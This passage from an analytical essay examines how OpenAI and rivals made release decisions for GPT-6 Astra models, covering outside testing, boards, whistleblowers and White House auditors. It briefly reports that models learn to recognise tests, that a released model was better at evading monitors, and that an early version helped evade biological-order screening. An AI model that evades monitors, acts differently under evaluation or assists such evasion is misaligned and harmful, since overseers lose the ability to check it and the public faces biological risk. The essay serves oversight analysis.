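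Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. This is reasonable if evaluation awareness has gone up, although similar scores could also mean the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The change in monitoring is more troubling. In September, OpenAI promised to keep any further loss of monitorability within a limit it did not specify. Two and a half months later, it released a model that was better at evading some monitors. The loss may have been within the limit, but nobody outside the company can check.

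One outside review did change the model. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, access on October 26. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group asked for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders, and an early version without the outer filters rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would probably have met a working filter anyway, but the fix gave the model a second layer of protection. The fix was possible because SecureBio delivered its first findings 18 days before the launch; its final report arrived only four days before.

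### Rivals and investors

OpenAI had plenty of commercial reason to hurry, though no public evidence shows that it cut a test short or lowered a standard as a result. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's launch, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor described OpenAI as "striving to regain the initiative". Each week of delay meant that more customers would build their work around a rival's model, and some would not come back.

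Pressure can also make a company more cautious. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while the public was paying close attention to AI accidents, one day before the leading companies signed safety commitments at the White House. A bad launch that week would have been unusually damaging to the company. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do when public attention was lower and a rival was ahead.

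A stock market listing also adds pressure both to release models and to disclose risks. Investors expect steady revenue growth, and staff who own shares may gain from a successful launch. But a company that misleads investors about its risks can face lawsuits. Anthropic disclosed in a prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research, and later the same month it delayed training its next model. A listing may therefore make a company more honest about its risks without making it more willing to give up revenue to reduce them.

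### Deciding before the pressure starts

OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability helped in August because it already existed, but there was no equivalent definition for the release decision. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and someone still has to decide under pressure what is sufficient. OpenAI could narrow that choice by publishing its limits on deception and on the loss of monitoring before it trains the next model.

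Separating roles addresses the problem of Lund's two hats. Under Measure 8.1 of the EU Code, a company can assign ownership of a risk to an executive such as the head of research or product. It should then have a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, support and monitor risk management. That second executive must not also run research or product development. This separation helps because the second executive does not have to explain a missed launch date. But the measure does not give that executive a veto, and a risk officer whose pay and job depend on the chief executive may still find it hard to object.

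A board can supply the missing authority if it hears the objections. The Thiokol engineers' objections to launching Challenger never reached NASA's most senior officials, and a board that receives only management's summary of the evidence is in the same position. It would be safer to require every release proposal to include the strongest objection in the objectors' own words, and to let the objectors speak to the board without their managers present. Directors may still share the pressure they are supposed to resist, because they also have a duty to the company's owners.

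Outside reviewers don't get a bonus for launching a model, but the company can limit their access and time. Apollo had three days and SecureBio had three weeks, and only SecureBio's review led to a known repair before release. The difference may be partly luck, since Apollo was studying a harder question. Still, a review needs to end early enough for the company to act on a bad result. A useful rule would be to start the countdown to launch when reviewers receive the final version of the model, and restart it if the company makes a major change.

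### Staff who object

People inside a company often see a problem before any board or reviewer does, but raising it can damage their careers. Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald, a manager who had opposed the Challenger launch and told the commission investigating the disaster about it, and restored him only after members of Congress intervened. California's SB 53 now bars large AI developers from retaliating against staff who work on severe risks and report them, and requires an anonymous channel for such reports. Signatories of the EU Code are also expected not to retaliate. These rules protect staff who report a concern, but they don't ensure that managers will take it seriously if it is vague.

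Two departures in autumn 2026 suggest that some staff had stopped relying on internal channels. In one of them, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded with a personal estimate of more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, but judged current models to be low-risk.

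By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The Astra pause and the cancelled release at least partly support that reply. Robinson's criticism deserves weight because he knew what went into the reports that outsiders have to rely on. But he was criticizing the culture as a whole, so his criticism does not identify a particular release that OpenAI should have stopped.

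On October 8, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged staff who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. Resignations can alert the public and make it harder for a company to recruit, but they also remove doubters from later decisions. If five people on a release team have doubts, and each independently has a 30% chance of raising them, there is an 83% chance that at least one speaks up. If two of the five have left, this falls to 66%. Whether leaving does more good than staying therefore depends on whether the company was taking the doubts its staff raised into account.

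### The White House auditors

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

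Auditors could check how deceptive GPT-6.1 Astra was, where OpenAI's limit on monitoring lies, and whether testers had wanted more time, all of which the Astra decisions left open. OpenAI would not have to publish anything useful to attackers or rivals. The auditors would need access to unreleased models and to the staff who test them. They would also have to report before a launch, to someone other than the executives responsible for it.

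An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a commercial reason to avoid disputes with it. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they work under binding accounting rules and can lose their licences. The AI companies have to hire their auditors a month before the government's minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so before those standards exist, the companies may already have decided much of what the first auditors can see.
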